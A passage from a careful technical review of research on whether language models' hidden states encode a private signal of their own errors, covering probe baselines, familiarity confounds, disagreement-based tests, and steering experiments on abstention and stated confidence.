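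Some models in *No Answer Needed* occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt pressed them for an answer. The probe scored these questions even lower than the ones the models tried and got wrong, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also measures confidence. They had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when computing the direction, which would pull the average for failures towards such cases, but the labels did not distinguish these replies from other errors. The pattern is consistent with models declining to answer because of this signal, but testing that would require changing the signal.

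Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, the probe gave its highest scores to those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest scores for a wrong answer was for the writer A. A. Milne, whose birth the model put ten years late. All three are famous, so the probe may have been responding partly to how familiar the person was.

### Real names and invented ones

Familiarity is easier to study directly. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (August 2026), Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco trained probes to separate real people, companies and products from invented ones. They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Because Pythia's training data is public, they could count how often a sample of the names appeared in it. Depending on the type of fact, the typical real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the typical invented name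 no more than twice.

They fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state at the last token of the name. Even the smallest models gave a usable signal, and those with more than 2 billion parameters gave AUROCs above 0.90. The probe worked best on layers just before the middle of the network. It did worst on people's birthplaces and places of death, perhaps because more of the invented names in that group appeared in the training text.

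A second probe, placed just before the answer, predicted whether the model was about to give a specific answer, such as a town, or a vague one, such as "a region in his country". It did no better than chance in the early layers and improved with depth. The models had both kinds of information, yet they overwhelmingly gave specific answers about invented entities as well as real ones.

Another language model had made up the names, so a probe might have recognized their style. Brzezinka's study of the Polish Bielik models also compares famous names with obscure real ones, which avoids this problem. A measure of how concentrated the network's activity was, which needs no training labels, separated these two groups with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. A linear probe separated famous names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 at every model size.

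The same study shows that familiarity may be a poor guide to accuracy. The hidden states of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. But when Brzezinka asked each model five times about 42 famous athletes, the smallest model did not get all five answers fully correct for any of them. The models with 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters did so for 2, 10 and 19 athletes. Under a more lenient grader, the counts for the four models were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models mostly failed by adding invented achievements to a correct identity, though some failures came from answers that ran into the length limit. Brzezinka also trained probes to separate right from wrong answers about the famous athletes, with inconsistent results. The best AUROC was 0.93, for the largest model, but one of the other probes did worse than the level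 that shuffled labels could reach.

### Recall and truth

Some researchers now take it as settled that hidden states encode whether an answer is correct. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of numerical questions about finance, treats this as a premise. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states instead mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge.

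In one of their examples, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama's name often appears near Chicago in training text, and the same association would correctly answer a question about where he began his political career. If the model produces both answers by the same process, its hidden states may be similar in both cases. When a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the process is different because her name contributes little to the answer.

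To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, meaning it depended on what the model had learned about the person. They called the rest *unassociated*. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

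The researchers then trained predictors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama.

| Information used | Correct answers vs associated errors | Correct answers vs unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Views of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

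Every method did well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. Mistral's results were similar, with scores at the end of the prompt of 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones. The Wikipedia figures also show that an observer could achieve much of the success on unassociated errors without looking inside the model.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers defined the groups. They classed errors as unassociated when the network made little use of the name, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which receives information from the name, should look different in these cases. This explains less about the hidden state at the name itself, which the network computes before the step they blocked. The cut-off is also rough, since it is an average, and some correct answers must fall below it. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden state does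 carry some information about whether a recalled answer is true.

Still, the results change how we should interpret a probe. A researcher who trains one on right and wrong answers has not told it to look for truth. It will learn whatever best separates the two groups, and if most of the errors concern unfamiliar people, that may be whether the model recalled anything about the person. About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated. A single probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on those and 0.69 on the other 16% would have an overall AUROC of

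0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89.

The probe's seemingly strong score would fall to 0.69 on a set of questions where all the errors were associated, even with the same model and probe. A probe's score therefore depends on the mix of errors in the task set T, which varies with the popularity of the subject. For the least viewed people on Wikipedia, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%.

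An associated error with a high probe score counts as a missed failure only if F means that the answer is wrong. The same is true of the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues studied. Under that definition, the failures the probe misses will tend to be about well-known people, whom users are likely to ask about.

Training a model to refuse questions has the same difficulty. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised its refusal rate for questions that led to such errors to only 33%.

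Even a probe that predicts errors well may add little to what the output already provides. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a predictor from the prompt, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers, then added a probe's score to it. One task was to supply the catalogue number of a security weakness or an attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it included a number that didn't exist. Adding the probe raised the AUROC on this task by only 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. There was little left to gain, since the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. On multiple-choice questions, where the probe's own score was lower, the gains were larger, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain was still 0.039 when the comparison included the full text of its response.

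## Ruling out clues that an outside observer could use

An outside observer can sometimes tell from the wording of a question that it is likely to be hard, just as they can tell from a catalogue number that an answer is likely to be wrong. A probe may therefore be predicting failure from cues that anyone could see without looking inside the model. (This is the environmental-cue explanation in Hampton's discussion of the dolphin.) A claim that the signal is private requires evidence that it predicts failure better than an outside observer could.

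*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several clues in common question sets that an outside observer could use to predict a model's errors. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, the subject alone predicts many of its errors. A question with two options is easier to guess than an open one. Some questions have incomplete answer keys. One key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so the grader would count "mathematics" as an error. A probe can learn to give such questions low scores without detecting anything about what the model has learned.

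Answers can contain clues too. In some test sets for error detectors, the researcher runs ready-made right and wrong answers through the model instead of having it write its own, a procedure called teacher forcing. A detector may then succeed by picking up differences in how the right and wrong answers were written. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that an artifact of teacher forcing inflated AUROCs by up to 0.43 across four of six widely used test sets. When the artifact was controlled for, most detectors did little better than chance. Two probes on upper-layer hidden states reached 0.91 on one test set, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on a harder one.

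### Giving the observer more to work with

The simplest control is a predictor trained only on surface features of the question, such as its length, its subject or whether it mentions a year. The researcher checks how much better the probe does than this predictor.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, accounted for one such clue, the date, when building a set of 784 questions. Models tend to be wrong about events that happened after their training ended, and nearly all of the questions mention a year, so a probe could do well just by detecting recent dates. Kazei therefore added obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Each probe also had to beat the best of four predictors that used only the wording of the question and basic facts about it.

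For Qwen3 1.7B, the hidden state improved the accuracy of predicting right answers by at most about 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. It added 7 points when predicting whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, the hidden state improved the prediction of right answers by 21 to 25 points. The same control can therefore account for nearly all of a probe's success with one model and much less of it with another. Kazei notes that Meta's training of Llama 3 included a stage aimed at questions the model got confidently wrong, which may partly explain the difference.

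A classifier that reads the whole question can find features that a list leaves out. Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly, using only the output of a separate text encoder and no information from inside Llama. The encoder had 22.7 million parameters, too few to have learned many facts. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets.

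The highest figure came from ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, on which a probe on Llama's hidden states reached 0.89 and the text classifier reached 0.83. On subjects absent from the training questions, the probe fell to 0.70 and the classifier to 0.58, so the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as the contribution of the model's self-awareness, and conclude that the contribution grows when shortcuts are removed. But a lead of 0.06 means more when the baseline is high. As a share of the distance between the classifier's score and a perfect score of 1, the lead fell from 35% to 30%, so whether it grew depends on the scale.

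A small encoder is also limited as an observer because it can't tell that a chemist is obscure unless the wording suggests it, whereas another large language model often can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on exam questions without seeing the answers. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. These figures are weak evidence, because Llama got about 78% of the exam questions right, so always predicting success would have scored about the same.

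However, other results in the study support the same conclusion. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. They also trained a smaller model on the combined past results of eight models. It predicted each model's results better than a copy trained on that model's results alone, with an average AUROC gain of 0.041.

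Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested a different task, predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, and found no advantage for self-prediction. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the code called the parameters "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". After training on examples of this kind, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other predicted its own. In a separate test, three tools for reading internal activity did not help an outside predictor that already had the transcript.

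### Testing on disagreements

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing a model with another model can hide a private signal, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which are similar in size. Three of their question sets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). Each model in turn was the target. The researchers recorded which questions the target got right and trained a self-probe to predict those results from the target's own hidden state at the end of the question. They also trained external probes to predict the same results from the hidden states of the other models, and from those of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers but doesn't answer questions. The scores are AUROCs on held-out questions,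 averaged over layers.

Ashuach and colleagues divide a hidden state into a public part, such as the question's subject, and a private part, such as whether the model retrieved the fact. If only the public part predicts success, an external probe should do as well as a self-probe.

On the full test sets, external probes mostly did as well as self-probes. In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage for any of the three models. In factual recall, only Gemma's self-probe had an advantage, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best for predicting the other models' results, so Gemma may simply have encoded the questions better.

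But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. To see why this matters, suppose a target and a peer answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 500 and both are wrong on 300. Only the target is right on 100, and only the peer is right on the other 100. The table shows how often two probes correctly predict the target's result. The first perfectly predicts the peer's results, and the second picks up only the difficulty that anyone could see.

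| | Both right (500) | Both wrong (300) | Only target right (100) | Only peer right (100) | All questions | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the peer's results | 500 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Picks up visible difficulty | 450 | 250 | 50 | 50 | 80% | 50% |

The first probe scores 80% overall using only what the target and its peer have in common. It is always wrong on the cases where the two models disagree, because the target's result is then the opposite of the peer's. A self-probe with a perfect private signal would score 100% both overall and on the disagreements.

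Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested their probes only on disagreements, but trained them on all the questions. If they had trained only on disagreements, every failure by the peer would have been a success for the target, so an external probe could have learned to predict the peer's result and reverse it.

On these subsets, self-probes beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of a model and a factual question set. The advantage was about 5% of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and 1. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as another source of external probes, the original three models' advantages ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, and seven of the nine were still statistically significant.

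The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth. At the best layers it was 0.03 to 0.08. This fits the idea that the private part of the signal comes from retrieving facts, which happens gradually as the network processes the question.

Self-probes showed no advantage in mathematics. On MATH, the three models' self-probes scored 0.004 to 0.011 below the best external probe. On GSM1K, external probes did better at most depths, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions.

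A further test suggests that much of the overall signal comes from how familiar the subject matter is. The researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, and trained probes on the target's hidden states for the list. On the factual sets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' lead over chance. They fell to chance on GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where a mention of a savings account reveals little about how hard the calculation is.

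### Whether the selection handicaps the external probe

The made-up table also shows a problem with testing on disagreements. The second probe beats the first by 50 percentage points on these cases, although it uses only public information. If the second were a self-probe and the first an external one, this gap would look like strong evidence of a private signal in the target. When a test includes only disagreements, information about the peer's own success becomes misleading, while information about the target's success remains useful.

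The published figures suggest that this affected the results. Each advantage is reported with the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that it closes, so the scores can be estimated. For Llama on TriviaQA, an advantage of 0.018 that closes 3.5% of the distance implies an AUROC of about 0.49 for the external probe and 0.50 for the self-probe. Averaged over layers, the self-probe on Llama's hidden states therefore did no better than chance on these questions, and it came out ahead because the external probe did slightly worse than chance. The highest self-probe scores on the factual disagreements were only about 0.57.

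Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that disagreements are simply harder questions. They reply that harder questions should have hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes fell further. But a handicap on external probes would also make them fall further.

The null result in mathematics is a better reply. The researchers selected disagreements there in the same way, so if the selection always favored self-probes, they should have had an advantage there too. On MATH, the selection seems to have affected both kinds of probe about equally. Both had AUROCs of roughly 0.4 for Llama and around 0.66 for Gemma.

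This rules out a purely mechanical effect, but not a handicap specific to factual questions. The external probe is misled only if the peer's hidden state contains information about the peer's own success. In mathematics, success may depend mostly on steps the model has not yet written, so the hidden state at the end of the question may contain little such information. The handicap could then affect external probes in factual recall but not in mathematics.

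Even a real handicap would not eliminate the private signal. If Gemma's hidden state contains information specific to Gemma's successes, and this information makes a probe less accurate at predicting Llama's successes, then Gemma has a private signal. But the selection makes it hard to judge how large the signal is and which of the two models has it.

A fairer test would hold the peer's result fixed, as the general definition of sensitivity does with any named cue. A researcher could take the questions that the peer got right and check whether the self-probe separates the target's right answers from its wrong ones better than the external probe does, then do the same for the questions that the peer got wrong. Predicting the peer's result would help little in either group, but it would not guarantee a wrong prediction about the target.

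### Twenty models answering yes or no

Moran and Whiting also studied how models differ, but used the models' stated confidence. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering factual recall, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. For SQuAD, a reading test, they removed the Wikipedia passages and asked each model whether it could answer without them. The models could reply only yes or no.

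On the benchmarks for facts, general knowledge and law, the models largely agreed on which questions were hard. They differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. Suppose two models give the same difficulty scores, from 0 to 1, to questions about chemists, but one answers yes below 0.8 and the other only below 0.4. They will disagree on every question scored between 0.4 and 0.8, and the first model will always be the one that answers yes.

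An ordinary correlation between the two models' answers would understate their similarity. Moran and Whiting instead used the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates from yes-or-no answers how closely the underlying ratings agree. On SQuAD, a single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in these estimated ratings. The mathematics and programming benchmarks had a more complicated structure but also violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

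The remaining variation could still reflect what each model knows about itself. To test this, they compared models in pairs, checking whether a model that says yes to a question does better on it than one that says no. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, averaged 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

Even this small effect vanished in comparisons between models with similar overall accuracy. A model that does better overall and also answers yes more often will produce a positive correlation even if it can't predict which particular questions it will answer correctly. The exception was MATH, a mathematics benchmark, where an average effect of 0.072 remained. That effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, which is consistent with the reasoning models' tendency to solve the problem first.

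The shared sense of difficulty was a limited guide to the models' actual performance. On SQuAD, a question's position on the shared confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with its position on a similar scale of performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting excluded questions on which nearly all the models gave the same reply about their ability or had the same result.

They also asked a few models the same yes-or-no question 20 times each, because the share of yes replies measures confidence more finely than a single reply. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, this share predicted the model's success with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average of all the models' single replies. The average was the better predictor in six of seven such comparisons, and the two were almost equal in the seventh.

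Moran and Whiting found no model-specific knowledge in stated confidence, even on factual questions, where Ashuach and colleagues found a private signal. Both findings can be true because a hidden state may contain information that doesn't affect the model's yes-or-no answer. Such a signal need not be a second-order representation, since a state can vary with the success of retrieval without representing that success. A probe also has an advantage over the model because the researcher trains it on thousands of the model's past successes and failures.

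Some direct evidence suggests that the yes-or-no replies discard information. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on surface features of the question and of the text that models wrote while judging their own ability, such as how often the text contained "maybe" or "wait". On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success better than the model's own repeated replies did. For GPT-4o on general knowledge, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for the replies.

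If a self-probe reaches at most about 0.57 on disagreements, the signal is weak enough that a single yes-or-no answer could easily fail to show it. Most of the 20 models were also much larger than the three that Ashuach and colleagues probed, so the findings from one study may not apply to the models in the other.

### What hidden states add to the output and the text

A self-probe that is no better than an outside predictor can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. One can test this by combining everything except the hidden state into one baseline, then measuring how much adding the hidden state improves it.

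In their study of security questions, Li and colleagues used a baseline that includes token probabilities and repeated answers, which an observer would have to run the model to obtain. This makes their test harder than one against public cues alone.

The table shows AUROCs for both tasks. For the multiple-choice questions, the baseline includes the full text of the response. The last column gives the improvement as a share of the distance between the baseline and 1.

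| Model | Task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Share of distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 17% |

The probe alone scored highest on the task where it added the least raw AUROC, but its improvement was about the same share of the remaining distance in all four cases. Li and colleagues also found a better way to read the hidden state. They turned each of Qwen's catalogue numbers into a separate statement that the number existed, then probed the hidden state for that statement. This raised the raw gain from 0.0016 to 0.0043, which is still small but closes 39% of the remaining distance.

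A weak baseline can make a probe look more valuable than it is. When the researchers left out the token probabilities and the signals from repeated answers, the gain from adding the hidden state increased, although the combined predictor became less accurate.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applied similar controls while a model was still working towards its answer. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, and the one studied, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times per token. Kirin first posted the study in July 2026 and rewrote it in November with stricter tests.

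The model had to read a few facts and rules and decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin's probe used the hidden states for the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in responses that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

Much of that lead disappeared against stronger baselines. A classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 0.641, and a language model fine-tuned on the same text reached 0.770, about level with the probe. On a second set of 1,164 harder problems, Kirin combined the token probabilities with facts about each problem, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.681, and the probe alone had 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, which closes about 17% of the gap between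 the baseline and a perfect score, similar to the gains Li and colleagues found. But the 95% interval for Kirin's gain of 0.053 ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero.

Kirin also found that an earlier version of the combined predictor had barely used the baseline. It compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers and a handful of surface features into one shorter list, in which the surface features had almost no weight. The combined score was in effect the probe's score alone, so it couldn't show what the hidden states added to the baseline.

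Another of Kirin's tests compares right and wrong responses to the same problem, so neither the problem's difficulty nor anything else about it can distinguish them. The model answered each problem four times, and the pairs came from problems it got right in some responses and wrong in others. The probe gave the right response a higher score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, but the word-based classifier did so in 75%, using the same opening tokens. Across a larger set of pairs, the probe was right in 76% of those where the wrong response stated its answer sooner than the right one, but in only 52% of the rest, so it may mostly have detected reasoning that was about to end too soon. On school mathematics problems and on a related version of the model, the probe's results were compatible with chance.

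In the logic task, the signal concerned the model's own processing, since it differed between two attempts at the same problem. But someone reading only the first few lines of each attempt could have predicted the outcome about as well. Once all four responses were finished, the early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how much the responses agreed.

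## Checking whether the system uses the signal

Even a private signal may not affect what the model does. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, both low when the model lacks information about a chemist's birthplace, and the next layer reads only the first. A probe fitted to the second number would predict failure well, but changing that number would not change any answer.

Researchers therefore test for use by altering the signal itself, usually in one of three ways.

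### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering, which Simhi and colleagues used to check their failure labels, adds a direction v of length 1 to the hidden state h, multiplied by the strength of the push, m:

h′ = h + m·v.

Ablation removes whatever the hidden state contains in that direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Patching replaces the hidden state at one token and layer with one recorded while the model was processing a different input.

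Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) is a direction in which unfamiliar names score higher, and the hidden state for a chemist's name is h = (3, 1). The signal is h·v = 2.6. Steering with m = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the signal to 4.6. Ablation gives (1.44, −1.08) and sets the signal to 0. If the model uses this signal to decide when to decline, steering should make it decline questions about famous chemists, and ablation should make it answer with a town when asked about invented ones. Patching the hidden state from an invented name into a question about a real chemist should also cause refusals, but patching carries over everything else about the name as well.

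Any large change to a model's activations can disrupt it enough that it stops answering properly. The researcher therefore repeats the test with random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If steering along v raises refusals from 20% to 70%, but random vectors raise them to 65%, very little of the effect is specific to v.

The researcher also has to measure the right outcome. *Reading the Room* (2026) tested a "confusion" direction in a world model, a network that predicts how its environment will change. Removing the direction lowered a probe's confusion score far more than removing any of 50 random directions did. On its own, this is weak evidence that the network uses the direction, because a probe that reads a direction will respond to its removal. Removing the direction affected the network's routing decisions in only three of five training runs and didn't clearly change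 its prediction error in any.

### Error signals in written reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied models that write out their working on mathematics problems. They trained a logistic-regression probe on 100 problems to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. The probe had an AUROC of about 0.95 when applied to the hidden state at the end of the working in their main model, Qwen 2.5 3B. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones.

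By the end of the working, though, the mistake may be visible in the text. In one example, the model calculated a farm's weekly milk by multiplying the daily amount by 30 instead of 7. The probe gave this solution an error score of 0.93, but a reader could also have spotted the mistake.

The result for the first step of the working is more informative. The probe had an AUROC of 0.787 on that step, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used only the step's words. Yuan and colleagues call the difference concealment because the hidden state seems to contain a warning that the text does not. But the probe's score comes from only 89 problems, with a 95% interval from 0.634 to 0.840. A classifier based on word frequencies is also poor at judging mathematics. In Kirin's logic task, a language model fine-tuned on the opening text did about as well as the probe.

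They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. The table shows accuracy before and after each attempt, or with and without the probe when the task was to choose among several solutions.

| Intervention | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the error direction while the model writes (best of five strengths) | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Choose among 12 solutions with the probe instead of at random | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
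| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Replace hidden states with those from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Blend the two sets of hidden states equally | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude from these results that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They compare it to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but not cure it.

Choosing among solutions and asking for revisions don't change the signal, so they test whether it is useful rather than whether the model uses it. The probe's poor choices also suggest that much of its 0.95 AUROC probably reflects how hard each problem was. Among the 3B model's solutions to the same problem, wrong ones had error scores averaging only 0.55 standard deviations higher than right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

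The two interventions that change hidden states have other weaknesses. Accuracy was 0% after blending, which suggests the method disrupted the network, but Yuan and colleagues report no comparison with random directions or hidden states from another wrong solution. Their simplified code rescales the hidden state before fitting the probe but shows no matching step before steering, so the steering may not have removed exactly the direction the probe uses. In the patching experiment, subtracting the error direction also raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The published percentages would fit a set of 15 problems, in which case the gain was only two problems.

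All the intervention experiments measured accuracy. Removing the error signal doesn't supply a missing step in a calculation, so accuracy could stay the same even if the model used the signal to decide when to be cautious. The relevant test would be to strengthen the signal and see whether the model lowers its stated confidence, hedges or checks its work.

In 65% of wrong solutions, the probe's error score was above 0.5 while the model's stated confidence was still 4 or 5. This correlation is the better evidence that the model doesn't use the signal.

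### Signals that change refusals and stated confidence

Signals about whether a model recognizes a name affect its refusals. Ferrando and colleagues found these signals in 2024 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One direction was active for names the model recognized and another for names it didn't, for basketball players, films, cities and songs alike. For example, the "known" direction was active for "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" direction for "Michael Joordan".

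They found these directions in a base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions, and used them to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse nearly every time. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one case made the model invent details about a player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They also edited the network's weights so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction, which greatly reduced refusals. For comparison, they used ten random directions from the same dictionary.

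The steering was very strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. The weight edit adds nothing to the hidden state, so it is better evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Adding the "unknown" direction also reduced the model's attention to the entity's name, even when the model knew the entity. Attention is the step that moves information from one token to later ones, so the signal may contribute to the failure it indicates by making it harder for the model to retrieve what it has learned.

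Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used more closely matched questions. They replaced the real entity in a question with a fictional one, so that "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" became "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" Using 64 such pairs, they took the difference between the average hidden states for the real and fictional questions as a direction for missing knowledge. They computed similar directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests.

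In Qwen3 4B, adding the missing-knowledge direction at some middle layers made the model abstain more often on both fictional and real entities, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often on fictional ones. Random directions had no effect. Directions from matched pairs worked better than directions from unrelated sets of questions, which probably also captured other differences between the sets.

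However, steering with the direction for one cause of abstention also affected abstention for the other causes, and the three directions partly overlapped. Steering along the missing-knowledge direction may therefore work partly by strengthening a general tendency to decline. Itai and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where it may already partly reflect a decision to decline. This objection applies less to the base model that Ferrando and colleagues examined, because nobody had trained it to refuse.

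The same problem affects the largest test of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues, whose study of abstention in GPT-4o appeared earlier, also steered Gemma 3 27B. They compared 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with 25 on which the preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the resulting direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers scaled this direction to 3% of the typical length of the hidden state and multiplied it by at most two.

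On 500 other questions, the abstention rate was 28.2% without steering. It rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Steering by equal amounts in the two directions had opposite effects, so general disruption is a poor explanation.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. This division is less informative than it looks because the model always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when "abstain" was more probable than every answer. A change in the gap between the probability of "abstain" and those of the answers will therefore account for much of the change in abstention almost by definition. The original direction also came from this gap,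 so it could encode a tendency to abstain as well as a lack of confidence.

Their test with instructed thresholds avoids this circularity, although it doesn't alter the signal directly. They told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Its confidence in the first round, when it couldn't abstain, still predicted whether it would abstain. The model was more cautious than instructed. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

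A signal that changes abstention may still predict failure poorly. Kumaran and colleagues steered a hidden state in Gemma that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of at most 0.59. Steering from low to high confidence raised the share of questions answered from 33.5% to 93%, so the model was using the signal, but accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

Stated confidence can also depend on a signal that forms before anyone asks the model how confident it is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked it to rate its confidence in them. Steering at the line break just after the answer, before the request for the rating's value, changed the rating. Steering at the next token had no effect.

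The researchers then patched hidden states between questions. Patching the hidden state from a low-rated question into a high-rated one lowered the rating, and patching in the other direction raised it. Patching between questions with similar ratings didn't produce these shifts, so the effect wasn't just due to bringing in information about a different question. This is good evidence that the hidden state after the answer helps determine the rating. It doesn't show that the rating is accurate, and the rating's AUROC was 0.71.

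### When a model has the information but doesn't act on it

A signal that can change whether a model abstains can still have little effect under an ordinary prompt. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested models on pairs of videos of simulated physical events. One video in each pair showed the outcome, while in the other a wall hid it or the video ended too soon. The benchmark also included questions that had no answer even when the model could see everything.

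Probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL 8B separated answerable from unanswerable cases with AUROCs of up to 0.91 on kinds of scene they weren't trained on. The layer was chosen using the test labels, so this figure is probably somewhat high. Steering a single layer could make the model abstain more or less often. But when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, the model abstained on only 28% of unanswerable cases.

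Telling the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised abstention to 39% on unanswerable cases, but also from 1% to 9% on answerable ones. The instruction therefore mostly made the model more likely to abstain in general. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro responded much better, with abstention rising from 30% to 86% on unanswerable cases and from 1.5% to 4.9% on answerable ones. Outsiders can't read Gemini's hidden states, so it isn't clear whether the prompt helped it use an existing signal or made it examine the videos differently.

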